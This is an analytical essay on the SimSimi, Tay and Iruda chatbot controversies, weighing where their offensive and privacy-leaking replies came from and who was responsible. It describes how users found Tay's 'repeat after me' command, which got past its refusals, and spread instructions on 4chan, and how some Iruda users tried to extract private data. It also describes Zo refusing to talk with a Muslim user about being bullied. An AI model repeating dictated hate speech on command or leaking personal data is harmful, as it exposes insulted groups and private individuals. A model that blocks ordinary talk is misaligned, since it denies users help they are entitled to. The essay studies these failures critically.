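SimSimi had some safeguards when the Irish children started using it. Webwise, an Irish guide to internet safety, describes a setting that switches off "bad words" and a way to report a reply as sexually explicit, as vulgar or violent, or as cyberbullying. The police in Northern Ireland noted that the app was rated 17+, but primary school pupils were evidently using it anyway. A filter for bad words would do little for a child whose classmates had taught the bot to call her ugly, because "ugly" is an ordinary word.

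In its later App Store description, the company puts more emphasis on its content policy and the people who break it. Users can report any taught line, and the company says it tries to act quickly against the account that created it. It also restricts the app by age because it says it cannot guarantee perfect safety. Chin and colleagues add that the company hides possible personal information, for example by replacing runs of digits with asterisks.

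Some users did not want a politer bot. On SimSimi's Brazilian App Store page, one reviewer complains that the app has become very dull and was much better before, even with the swearing. Another says that without the jokes it isn't funny at all. These reviews show that some people valued the app for the material that led to its suspension. If the company had decided what to keep based on those users' approval, the swearing would have stayed. A few reviews can't show what most Brazilian users preferred, though, and people who liked the change had less reason to write.

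News reports give a one-sided picture of what people taught SimSimi, because journalists and campaigners were looking for abuse. The Next Web's writer concluded from using the bot that most of what it said was extremely rude or even racist. But one App Store reviewer said the bot kept calling them cute and proposing marriage.

Chin and colleagues studied a much larger sample, but only of conversations about depressive moods. They classified the messages and SimSimi's replies in 6,850 exchanges with English-speaking users in five countries from 2016 to 2021. They counted 2,417 of 3,108 replies (77.7%) as therapeutic, meaning that the bot expressed empathy, listened actively or asked an open question. Those 3,108 were fewer than half of the replies in the sample. If the rest were irrelevant or impossible to classify, about 35% of all replies were therapeutic.

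Even the lower figure is evidence against the idea that SimSimi's users mostly taught it abuse. The company supplied the data and had filtered the bot's replies, so the sample cannot show everything that people tried to teach. But many of the people who taught the bot how to answer someone sad evidently chose something kind. Some of them may also have taught it insults about politicians or classmates. SimSimi stores each answer under the question it belongs to, so the database would not connect a kind reply to "I'm sad" with an insult stored under a classmate's name.

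## Where Tay's offensive tweets came from

Users of Microsoft's Tay could make the bot post a sentence of their choice on Twitter almost at once, under its own name. This was much faster than teaching SimSimi, where a line stayed in the database until another user asked a question that triggered it. Within a day of its launch on 23 March 2016, Tay had praised Hitler and said the Holocaust was made up, and Microsoft had taken it offline.

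Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets word for word, and some of the rest probably came from material that Microsoft gave the bot before the launch. The surviving evidence supports these two explanations better than the usual one, that Tay learned racism from the people who talked to it.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft hoped Tay would repeat the success XiaoIce had had in China. It gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. Tay sent its first message, "hellooooooo world!!!", on the morning of Wednesday 23 March (Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*).

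Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, pieced together what happened next on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He searched Twitter threads and /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people who hold mainstream opinions. The first /pol/ thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours its readers taunted the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on a command that made Tay post whatever someone typed after "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with proof that they worked.

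Thomas does not give a time zone. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off just past midnight, presumably Eastern time. Tay ran for about 16 hours, so it must have started at around 8:00 a.m. Eastern. If Thomas's times are also Eastern, people had the instructions for Tay's last seven hours, and if they are Pacific, for its last four. Either way, the instructions appeared more than halfway through Tay's run, so dictation is a less likely explanation for anything offensive it tweeted in the morning.

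Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets by The Verge's count, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft's staff seem to have intervened during the day. Users had been pressing Tay to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and it told one of them "i think i do". It later answered such questions with a few nearly identical lines, including "Gamer Gate sux." The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) cited this as a sign that the bot's editorial staff were correcting it. The staff had also written some answers in advance. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

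Microsoft spent hours deleting Tay's worst tweets and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked users who had provoked them. On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, describes it tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to itself and several other accounts, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. This was presumably a stock reply to people who sent messages too quickly, which Tay kept triggering by answering itself. Apart from a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, this second failure was more annoying than offensive. Microsoft then made the account private.

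### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Tay could have got an offensive tweet from the user who had just written to it, from data Microsoft collected before the launch, or from other users earlier that day. The same words should also appear in whichever source the tweet came from.

| Explanation | Where to look for the same words |
|---|---|
| Echoing on command | In the user's own message just before Tay's tweet, after "repeat after me" |
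| Pre-launch data | In something a person wrote before 23 March |
| Online learning | In a message that somebody else sent Tay earlier on 23 March |

Searching for an exact match works well if Tay stored and reused whole lines, but it might find nothing if Tay was a generative model.

### Echoing on command

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, was one of the first to notice the command that made Tay repeat what users typed. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he explains that a user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last tweet, which seemed to show a Microsoft product endorsing Nazism unprompted.

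Ottenheimer reports that he analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones. He published only a small, non-random sample, so nobody else can check how often this happened. The Verge also searched the tweets and concluded, more cautiously, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The same user then tried the "repeat after me" command, and it worked. Because the user and the subject were the same both times, the command must have made the difference, apparently by bypassing whatever had made Tay decline. Tay was still refusing in ordinary conversation, so the exchange is evidence against BuzzFeed News' conclusion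 that the bot had absorbed hate speech and begun to produce it by itself.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows why the command was there. Thomas first guessed that developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it. In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, a hand-written chatbot whose rules anyone can download. He had found a copy of those rules with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". This is rather weak evidence, though Ottenheimer calls it scientific proof. In that copy, the reply to "repeat after me" is a request to have a conversation instead of playing word games, and the program repeats text only when told "repeat this". Microsoft may equally have meant the command as a game, since Tay also offered horoscopes, jokes and Two Truths and a Lie.

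Another of Tay's games went wrong in a similar way. Users could send Tay a photograph, and it would circle a face and add a caption. BuzzFeed News shows it doing this to a picture of Donald Trump and then to one of Hitler. Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, notes in *TayAndYou* (2016) that the bot had only a few captions, so users could easily find a photograph that turned one into an insult or a compliment to a dictator. Microsoft presumably wrote or approved the captions, which became offensive because of the photographs users chose.

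### Lines Tay may have had before the launch

Merity argues that Tay was toxic before the public used it. He shows one of Tay's replies that many people found witty and an almost identical one that somebody had posted a month earlier. He writes that the replies that got the most attention, whether clever or offensive, were probably mostly near-exact repeats of older ones.

His example is good evidence that Tay reused at least one old line, but he gives no count to support "most". He also doesn't say how many replies he checked or how many of the repeats were offensive. Since Tay copied a witty line from February, it could have copied a racist one in the same way, but the example doesn't show how often that happened.

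Other evidence makes copying more plausible. Neff and Nagy describe Tay as built on XiaoIce's technology, which stores past conversations, searches them and ranks the possible answers. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, called it a search engine, though Thomas could not verify the claim. A bot that searches old conversations would produce the kind of repeat that Merity found, but so might a neural network that had memorised parts of its training data.

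OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes Tay's website, where Microsoft said the bot's main source of data was public data that the team had anonymised and then "modeled, cleaned and filtered". This does not contradict Merity, because anonymising a line removes the writer's name but leaves the opinion, and cleaning is never perfect. If only one reply in a thousand had been offensive, Tay would still have sent about 96 offensive tweets, enough to make headlines. People looking for bad replies would have pushed the number up by asking about subjects such as Hitler.

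Even perfect cleaning would have left in some harmless lines that could become offensive as replies. New America reports that a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust happened, and Tay replied, "It was made up", with clapping hands. Someone might have written those four words about a film or a rumour. If so, Tay reused a harmless sentence where it meant something else, as Cleverbot did with "I'm human". This is only a guess about one tweet, but it shows why a team that checks lines one at a time can miss the worst thing a bot will say, since a line may be offensive only as the answer to a particular question.

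Tay's contradictions are also consistent with a bot drawing on lines written by many people. The Verge reported that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also tweeted "i love feminism now". When people sent it the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman and former Olympic athlete, it called her a hero in one reply and denied that she was a real woman in another. Nobody had dictated either reply. People on Twitter disagreed about Jenner long before March 2016, so a bot drawing on their old conversations would have had lines expressing both opinions from the start.

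### Whether Tay learned from Twitter

The claim that Twitter users corrupted Tay requires that what one person typed could change how the bot spoke to others. Fortune reported at the launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, and OnMSFT listed the details it would use, such as a user's nickname, favourite food and relationship status. A bot that learns only in this way might become ruder to a rude user while treating everyone else as before.

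Microsoft's publicity left both possibilities open. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, told BuzzFeed that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Walker (2016) quotes a longer version, in which London meant that Tay would get smarter in "how she can speak to you". That sounds more like tailoring replies to each user than learning from a crowd. The best evidence for online learning is a statement Microsoft emailed to Business Insider on 24 March. In it, the company said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were interacting with it. The statement is official but vague, and Microsoft wrote it in a hurry.

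Thomas originally wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system and became available for later conversations, so trolls were poisoning the bot as well as making it repeat their words. After searching further for evidence of this, he added an update saying he now thought it was wrong. He had found no evidence that Tay reused the dictated text, and it seemed to have repeated the words only immediately after the command.

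This retraction counts against the learning theory, but not decisively. Thomas does not say how many tweets he searched, and Microsoft was deleting the most offensive ones at the time. If Tay did reuse a dictated slur, that tweet may have been among the first Microsoft deleted.

He also describes a case in which the learning theory was right. A developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that their chatbot had become casually racist a day or two after they switched it on. They checked the logs and traced its anti-Asian remarks to one vitriolic user. They left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and after a few months it was much less racist, though it still made occasional racist remarks. One person can therefore spoil a bot that learns online. The developer could prove this from the logs, but only Microsoft had the logs for Tay.

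Tay also probably received too few tweets to change the whole character of a neural network that had already learned from millions of conversations. Heinz (2016), in *TayTweets Dataset*, asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone had saved Tay's tweets, and one of them found that about 122,000 tweets from 23 and 24 March mentioned the bot. That is less than 2% of the 7.5 million rows on which Existor trained its small network, and it includes tweets from people who were only talking about Tay. A retrieval-based chatbot could have changed much faster, because it can send a new line to the next person who says something similar. If Tay turned racist in an afternoon by learning, it probably did so by storing lines, but Thomas failed to find copies of those lines.

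### The reply about Ricky Gervais

The Guardian found the tweet that best tests the three explanations. During a dull conversation, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. The correct answer is yes. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism."

Thomas recovered the thread from Google's cache and confirmed that no "repeat after me" came before the reply, which The Verge and The Washington Post also treat as unprompted. The user had asked an ordinary question. Ottenheimer dismisses the exchange as an illogical sequence from a determined attacker, but he gives no evidence of a command. Dictation therefore cannot account for everything Tay said about Hitler.

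Thomas thought the sentence looked like one that a language program had composed from a large body of text. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have said that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. The program seems to have filled a sentence frame with words that often occur near "atheist". People had been arguing online about Hitler and atheism for years, so Tay could have picked up that association before its launch.

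A troll could also have fed Tay something about Hitler and atheism that afternoon, but this explanation is less convincing because the reply doesn't attack anyone the trolls were attacking. A mob that wanted Nazi propaganda is also unlikely to have taught the bot to use Hitler as an insult. The reply is offensive mainly to Gervais and to atheists, and it contains no swear word or slur that a filter could have caught. I think it came from the pre-launch data, though an old tweet with the same words would be better evidence than the reply's style.

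### Microsoft's explanation and the missing tweets

In his apology, Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He wrote that Microsoft had given the bot filters, tested it with diverse groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a critical oversight for this attack. The Washington Post pointed out that he did not say what the oversight was.

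The "repeat after me" command fits Lee's description well, since somebody published instructions on /pol/ and other people followed them. But the attack was less organised than "coordinated" suggests, because /pol/ users had spent hours getting nowhere before somebody found the command by accident. Lee's explanation also doesn't cover the Gervais reply or the remarks about Jenner, which needed no attack. And it differs from Microsoft's statement of 24 March, which had attributed Tay's behaviour to learning. Repeating a sentence on command and learning from users are different faults, and Microsoft never said publicly how much each had contributed.

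Outsiders can no longer determine where Tay's offensive tweets came from. Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to WBOI (2016). Heinz searched for the tweets in April 2016 with a tool that found 122,000 mentions of Tay but none of Tay's own tweets, because Microsoft had locked the account. The Internet Archive had some snapshots from 24 March onwards, and other people had kept screenshots. Heinz objected that screenshots would contain the most inflammatory tweets and only "a fraction of a fraction" of the total.

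That makes it impossible to say what share of the 96,000 tweets was offensive, or what share of the offensive ones users had dictated. Somebody with a hundred screenshots of Nazi slogans could not tell whether Tay had sent a hundred such tweets or five thousand. But the evidence does support a rough ranking of the causes. Tay certainly echoed users, and this accounts for many of the worst tweets. It certainly reused older material in one case and likely did so in others. It may also have learned online, but nobody has produced a tweet that only online learning could explain.

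### Who was responsible

Most journalists who blamed someone for the tweets blamed Twitter users. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 stories from news sites widely read in Spain. Journalists held Twitter users responsible in 40% of the stories (about 22) and Microsoft in 17% (about ten). A third of the stories treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed. Only 12% mentioned harm to women or to the ethnic and religious groups that the tweets insulted.

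The case against the users is strongest for the tweets they dictated, because they chose the words, knew what they meant, and wanted Tay to publish them. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues hold that users should answer for their own messages, but that only Microsoft must account for Tay's. That distinction is hard to maintain when a user wrote a message so that Tay would repeat it word for word. It makes more sense for the Gervais reply, where the user only asked a question.

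Neff and Nagy explain Tay's behavior through what they call symbiotic agency, meaning that people act through a technology while the technology shapes what they can do. They therefore don't blame either the users or the machine alone. They point out that similar software had behaved well in China, so the outcome depended on the setting as well as the code. In 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, they found two main attitudes, neither of which they consider satisfactory. Some people saw the bot as a victim that reflected the ugliness of humanity, while others saw it as a threat and the beginning of a science-fiction disaster.

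A dictated tweet illustrates their idea, since it took a troll to write the sentence, a program that would repeat it, and a Twitter account with a large audience and Microsoft's name behind it. But knowing how everyone contributed does not settle who should have acted differently. Neff and Nagy quote the designer Caroline Sinders, who called it a design flaw if a bot "can be taught to be racist" and thought Twitter's history of harassment should have warned Microsoft. After a user got Tay to tweet an insult at the game designer Zoe Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, Quinn likewise wrote that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

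In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the fullest argument that Microsoft should have known better. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers should be more cautious with such software because they cannot know in advance how it will behave, and that this uncertainty does not excuse them. A company that releases it to the public should expect it to go wrong in ways nobody has predicted. They want developers to control what the software learns from at first, disclose what they do not understand about it, and test it for longer than ordinary programs. They also want outside boards to review it, as review boards do for university experiments on people.

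Miller and colleagues assume that Tay's learning caused the trouble. If the main cause was a fixed command to repeat what users typed, Tay's worst behaviour was entirely predictable, because a program that repeats whatever people type will repeat slurs. This makes Microsoft look worse. Thomas blames poor quality control, and a tester who knew about the command could have found the problem in a minute by typing something vile after "repeat after me". Miller and colleagues are right that somebody should have foreseen the problem, but doing so required much less foresight than they suggest.

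Microsoft had some reason for confidence. BuzzFeed News notes that the company had released similar bots in China and Japan without anything like this happening. But researchers had known for a decade that many people abuse chatbots, and Wallace had long warned against letting a bot learn from them.

Miller and colleagues add that Microsoft should have had people watching Tay, especially on the first day. If a moderator needs five seconds for each tweet, eight or nine moderators could have read all 100 tweets Tay sent each minute before they went out. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, technology analyst Azeem Azhar also suggested that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for a few days, even if that meant slower replies, or drawn up a blacklist of terms.

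How much blame users deserve depends on where the tweets came from. If users dictated a tweet, they share the blame with Microsoft, which let them do it. If Tay took the tweet from older data, the person who wrote it may never have heard of Tay, and the user who prompted it may have meant no harm. Microsoft is almost entirely responsible for those tweets because it had chosen and cleaned the data.

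### Zo and the blocked subjects

According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft replaced Tay with another chatbot, Zo. Zo was much more cautious, and when a user brought up politics or religion, it usually refused to discuss them and suggested another subject.

This would have stopped many of the conversations that embarrassed Microsoft in 2016, but it did not stop Zo from raising a forbidden subject itself. In 2017 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported that Zo had called the Qur'an very violent in reply to a question about healthcare. The block seems to have worked mainly on what users typed, and healthcare was evidently not a blocked subject, so Zo's reply got through.

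Zo also refused to talk to people who had said nothing objectionable. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who wrote about the bot in 2018, told it that she sometimes got bullied, and it replied sympathetically. When she told it that she got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in discussing religion.

Such a filter treats a slur against Muslims and a Muslim's account of her own day as the same thing, because both contain a word it blocks. Its mistakes fall mostly on the groups that Tay had insulted. A Christian or an atheist could easily talk to Zo about their life without mentioning religion, but a Muslim would have to leave part of theirs out. Microsoft had made it harder both for trolls to get the bot to talk about minorities and for members of those minorities to talk about themselves.

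## How Iruda answered with sentences from private messages

South Korea's privacy regulator established where Iruda's sentences came from, which nobody outside Microsoft could do for Tay. Young women had written them on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, presumably mostly to their partners. These women were not trying to provoke a chatbot, yet Iruda's remarks about minorities caused much the same outcry as Tay's.

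Scatter Lab launched Iruda (also written Lee Luda in English) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Its persona was a 20-year-old female student. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that the bot had more than 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers. The company announced on 11 January that it was suspending the bot.

### The two apps behind the chatbot

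Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Science of Love and TextAt, that analysed people's relationships. Users of Science of Love uploaded a KakaoTalk conversation with a partner and paid a fee for an estimate of how much affection the messages showed. The company therefore received both sides of many private conversations.

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a reply database, and that Iruda answered by selecting one of them.

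The model learned from the 9.4 billion sentences which remarks tend to follow which. When somebody wrote to Iruda, the model looked for the stored sentence that best continued the conversation. According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, it held its data as vectors, or lists of numbers. In such systems, remarks that people use in similar ways usually get similar numbers, so a program can connect "are you a robot?" with "is this a machine?" more easily than Cleverbot could.

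The reply database was about 1% the size of the training data. If a 40-year-old man uploaded his messages to Science of Love, they could influence which sentence Iruda picked, but Iruda would never send one of his sentences. Every opinion in its replies was in the words of women in their twenties, because Scatter Lab had chosen their messages for the reply database.

### What Iruda said about minorities

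In *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations*, Bu lists the replies that caused most of the anger. When a user asked about lesbians, Iruda answered "disgusting" and "creepy". When a user asked, "What if someone is disabled?", it replied, "They have no choice but to die." It said Black people "look creepy", and it called the subway seats for pregnant women "disgusting".

These are translations, and the wording varies between reports. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), the reply about lesbians begins "I really hate them". The essay *AI Chatbot 'Lee Luda' and Data Ethics* (2021) gives a longer, secondhand version of the exchange. In it, the user asked why, and Iruda added that it would rather die than date a lesbian.

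### Names, addresses and account numbers

Users also reported that Iruda had sent them real names and detailed addresses, and Choi mentions bank account numbers. Some people told the bot a pet name from a past relationship and thought it began to write like their ex. An unusual pet name could have led the search to sentences from the same couple's messages, but people who miss someone may also see a resemblance in a stranger's texts.

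Scatter Lab replied that it had removed names, phone numbers, addresses, digits and English from the data. If it had removed every digit, Iruda could not have disclosed an account number. Names are harder to detect because Korean names contain no digits or Latin letters, and some given names, such as Haneul ("sky"), are also everyday words.

There is better evidence that Scatter Lab's cleaning missed some names. The company had posted AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. The commission found 22 given names and 34 place names in them, or one given name per 65 sentences. At the same rate, the reply database would have contained about 1.5 million given names, though the company may have cleaned it more thoroughly.

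In an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, later said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. He was answering a question about whether Iruda had repeated its database word for word, so he was probably talking about the alleged leaks. The company apologised for Iruda's remarks about minorities and did not call them fake.

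### How users treated Iruda

Some users tried to make Iruda say sexual things and then posted the results. The Korea Herald mentions message-board posts with titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave". Kim wrote that he had expected this because people had treated the company's earlier bots the same way. He added that it made little difference whether the user or the bot was male or female.

The best count of what users were doing comes from *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which used 609 screenshots of conversations that people had posted on a fan forum while the service was running. Three native Korean speakers sorted the screenshots by what the user seemed to want.

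| What the user was doing | Screenshots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Just chatting, with no test in mind | 300 | 49% |
| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
| Raising a social issue to see the reaction | 70 | 11% |
| Playing a dating game or "taming" the bot | 59 | 10% |
| Harassing the bot or trying out hate speech | 51 | 8% |
| Trying to extract private information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" meant treating Iruda as a sexual object and training it to answer as the user liked. Taming, harassment and hate speech together account for 18% of the screenshots. The share among all users could be much higher or lower, because people posted the conversations they thought others would enjoy, and most users never posted anything.

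This behaviour probably had no effect on what Iruda told other people. Kim said that the bot would not immediately learn from its conversations with users. If so, a user who made Iruda submissive changed only their own conversation, and the next user got replies from the same database as before. Parke (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, nevertheless wants regulation to cover abusive users as well as companies, because users help to shape what such a bot becomes. Iruda's users could shape it within a conversation and by giving it a reputation.

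### How far this differs from Tay

Kim rejected comparisons with Tay mainly because Iruda did not learn from its users straight away. The /pol/ users who dictated Tay's worst tweets could not have done the same to Iruda unless it had a similar command for repeating text, and no one has reported one. Iruda's sentences were in its database before anyone used it. Some of Tay's behaviour, such as its reply about Ricky Gervais, probably also came from older data.

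The sentences are also better evidence of what people think than Cleverbot's logs because they came from private messages. The women were writing to somebody they knew and expected no one else to read the messages, so they had no reason to shock an audience or test a machine. But couples also tease each other, exaggerate, and agree with things to avoid an argument, and a message sent in a bad mood may not express what the sender thought the next morning. Even when the women meant what they wrote, they had not chosen to say it to hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

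### Writers, questions and matching

If Iruda's replies were stored sentences, somebody wrote each of the offensive ones, but not necessarily about the group in the user's question. "Disgusting" might have described a cockroach or reheated fish. Korean speakers usually leave out a subject that is clear from the context, so the translator may have added the "they" in "They look creepy." Most of the replies in the news reports also leave unclear what the writer was describing, so we can learn little about the writer from them.

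A reply that names the group is different, because hardly anyone would write that they would rather die than date a lesbian unless they were writing about lesbians. If the second-hand report is accurate and the translator did not add the word "lesbian", the prejudice was in the message before Scatter Lab collected it.

Users' questions explain less of Iruda's cruel answers. "What if someone is disabled?" doesn't invite a cruel answer the way "Disabled people are useless, aren't they?" would. But screenshots can leave out what the user typed earlier, and some people were certainly trying to provoke Iruda. Kim said there were "so many ways to tempt" an AI into discriminatory remarks. Choi reports 70 million conversations by early January, so users also had an enormous number of replies to choose from. If one conversation in 100,000 had contained something hateful, there would have been 700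 to post. We can tell from the screenshots that Iruda could make such remarks, but not how often it did.

The matching step could produce prejudice that nobody had written. The model learned from conversations which replies tend to follow which messages, and those conversations will have included many short, strong answers to questions about what somebody thinks of something. "I hate it" is a plausible reply whether the question is about coriander or lesbians, and the model selected replies for plausibility, even if they were vile. "I've never really thought about it" is also plausible, and nobody has explained why the model selected the hostile replies instead.

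The matching step, then, may fully explain the one-word replies, while a reply that names a group more likely reflects its writer's views. To check, someone would have had to look up each sentence and read the message it originally answered. Koo reports that Scatter Lab decided on 15 January 2021 to discard the database and the model as soon as the investigators had finished, and the company later said it had erased them. This was probably right for the women who wrote the messages, but it also destroyed the best evidence of why Iruda gave these replies.

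### What Scatter Lab said about the remarks

Scatter Lab told Chea (2021, *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*) that Iruda's comments "do not reflect the company's stance". SimSimi's developer had made much the same defence, with somewhat more reason, because SimSimi's users knew they were writing lines for a bot. Scatter Lab had chosen the group of writers, the messages and the method of selecting among them. Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the internet company Daum, wrote at the time that human subjectivity enters an AI through its design and the choice of data, and that Scatter Lab should suspend Iruda until it had passed basic tests for discrimination.

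Scatter Lab had tested Iruda before the launch. Kim told Chea that some 2,000 people had tried the bot for about six months, and that the company had banned biased and violent words that came up. He thought these measures had failed because 820,000 people eventually talked to Iruda. The difference in scale could explain part of the failure. If a certain remark came up for one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would have about an 18% chance of finding it, while about 82 of the 820,000 users would see it.

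But a question about lesbians is common enough that a tester could have asked it on the first day. Banning the words "disgusting" and "creepy" would have been impractical, because a 20-year-old who never used them would sound odd. Kim had also conceded in January that a keyword filter could not stop every inappropriate conversation.

### A joke that reaches the wrong person

Suppose a man with a sprained ankle texts his girlfriend, "What if I never walk again?" She answers, "Then I'm leaving you lol." He knows she is joking because she has brought him dinner every night for a week.

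Her sentence goes into the reply database. A year later, a teenager who uses a wheelchair asks Iruda, "What if I never walk?" The model selects her sentence, "Then I'm leaving you lol," as a natural reply and sends it.

The words are the same, but "you" now refers to a disabled stranger, and no dinner is on the way. The boyfriend could have told his girlfriend that the joke had hurt him, and she would have apologised, but she will never know that the teenager read it.

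Someone checking her sentence for prejudice would have passed it, since it contains no slur and doesn't mention disability. Removing names would not have changed it. Kim seems to have understood the problem, because he gave the example of "I don't like that person", which is harmless in one conversation and discriminatory in another.

Scatter Lab had made the problem harder to solve by trying to protect privacy. According to Koo, the company stressed that the database stored each sentence separately. This makes it harder to reconstruct a couple's conversation, but it also removes the message that shows what a reply meant. A reviewer who had both messages could at least have seen that the woman was joking about a sprained ankle.

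Some sentences were no worse when Iruda reused them in a new conversation. After the suspension, one user wrote to the company that Iruda had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not. Presumably a woman had first written the greeting to somebody else, but it also suited this user because a birthday greeting means nearly the same thing whoever sends it.

### Consent and the 2021 fine

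People had given their messages to Science of Love for an analysis of their relationships. Its privacy policy said that Scatter Lab would use the information for "new service development". In January 2021 Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users specifically about this, but Asia Economy reported that the company still saw "no legal issue" with their consent.

The commission disagreed, ruling on 28 April 2021 that people who simply logged in had not agreed to this use, because nobody reading the phrase "new service development" would expect a chatbot to repeat their messages. The company had therefore used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

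This was one of eight violations, and the names on GitHub were another. Scatter Lab had also collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had closed their accounts. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* mentions accusations that more than 200,000 children were involved, as the services did not check anyone's age. The company had to pay 103.3 million won (about 92,900 US dollars, or about 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users), slightly more than half of it as a penalty and the rest as an administrative fine.

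Even a clearer policy would have covered only half of the people in the conversations. *AI Chatbot 'Lee Luda' and Data Ethics* points out that the users' partners had never given consent. They may not have known that the other person had uploaded their messages. If the reply database included messages from women who were such partners, Iruda was repeating the words of people who had never opened either app.

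The decision did not address Iruda's remarks about lesbians or disabled people. Chea noted in January that nobody had reported any investigation of the remarks. A company with proper consent for every message could have released a bot that made the same contemptuous remarks about minorities without committing any of the eight violations.

### The lawsuit

Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that about 300 people began a group lawsuit in January 2021 over the use of their data. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that it did not need consent because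 training a chatbot was "scientific research".

*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person. If each of the original 300 or so received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 120 million won, slightly more than the fine. If all 600,000 users could claim even the minimum, it would owe 60 billion won. Scatter Lab appealed, and no court appears to have ruled on the appeal.

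### What the company changed for the relaunch

Scatter Lab later brought the bot back as Iruda 2.0. Kim had told Chea about the planned changes in August 2021, while his staff were still working on them. The company was asking Science of Love's users for consent again under new terms, and outside experts were regularly assessing how it removed identifying details. Scatter Lab also published an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist", which *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) describes as the company's response to the controversy.

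The largest change was to the replies. Kim said the new Iruda would only use sentences that were not in its database. If it had learned "I'm still doing this", for example, it might say "I'm working hard". This should prevent people from finding their own messages in a stranger's chat, provided the model never reproduces a sentence by accident. It does much less to prevent prejudice, because a new sentence can express the same opinion as an old one. A model that has learned "lesbians are disgusting" could still produce "I can't stand lesbians", even if no one had written that sentence.

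Scatter Lab would have three people check whether each piece of data was discriminatory, using guidelines that the company based on government guidance, research on AI ethics and what Kim called "social and cultural universality". Kim admitted that such judgements were subjective but hoped that using three reviewers would make them more objective.

The fan-forum screenshots suggest that this helps only up to a point. Three people judged each item there too, and their agreement was 0.76 for attempts to raise social issues but only 0.55 for hate speech and harassment, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They were judging what users intended rather than stored messages, but both tasks depend on context. Three reviewers may also agree because they share a prejudice.

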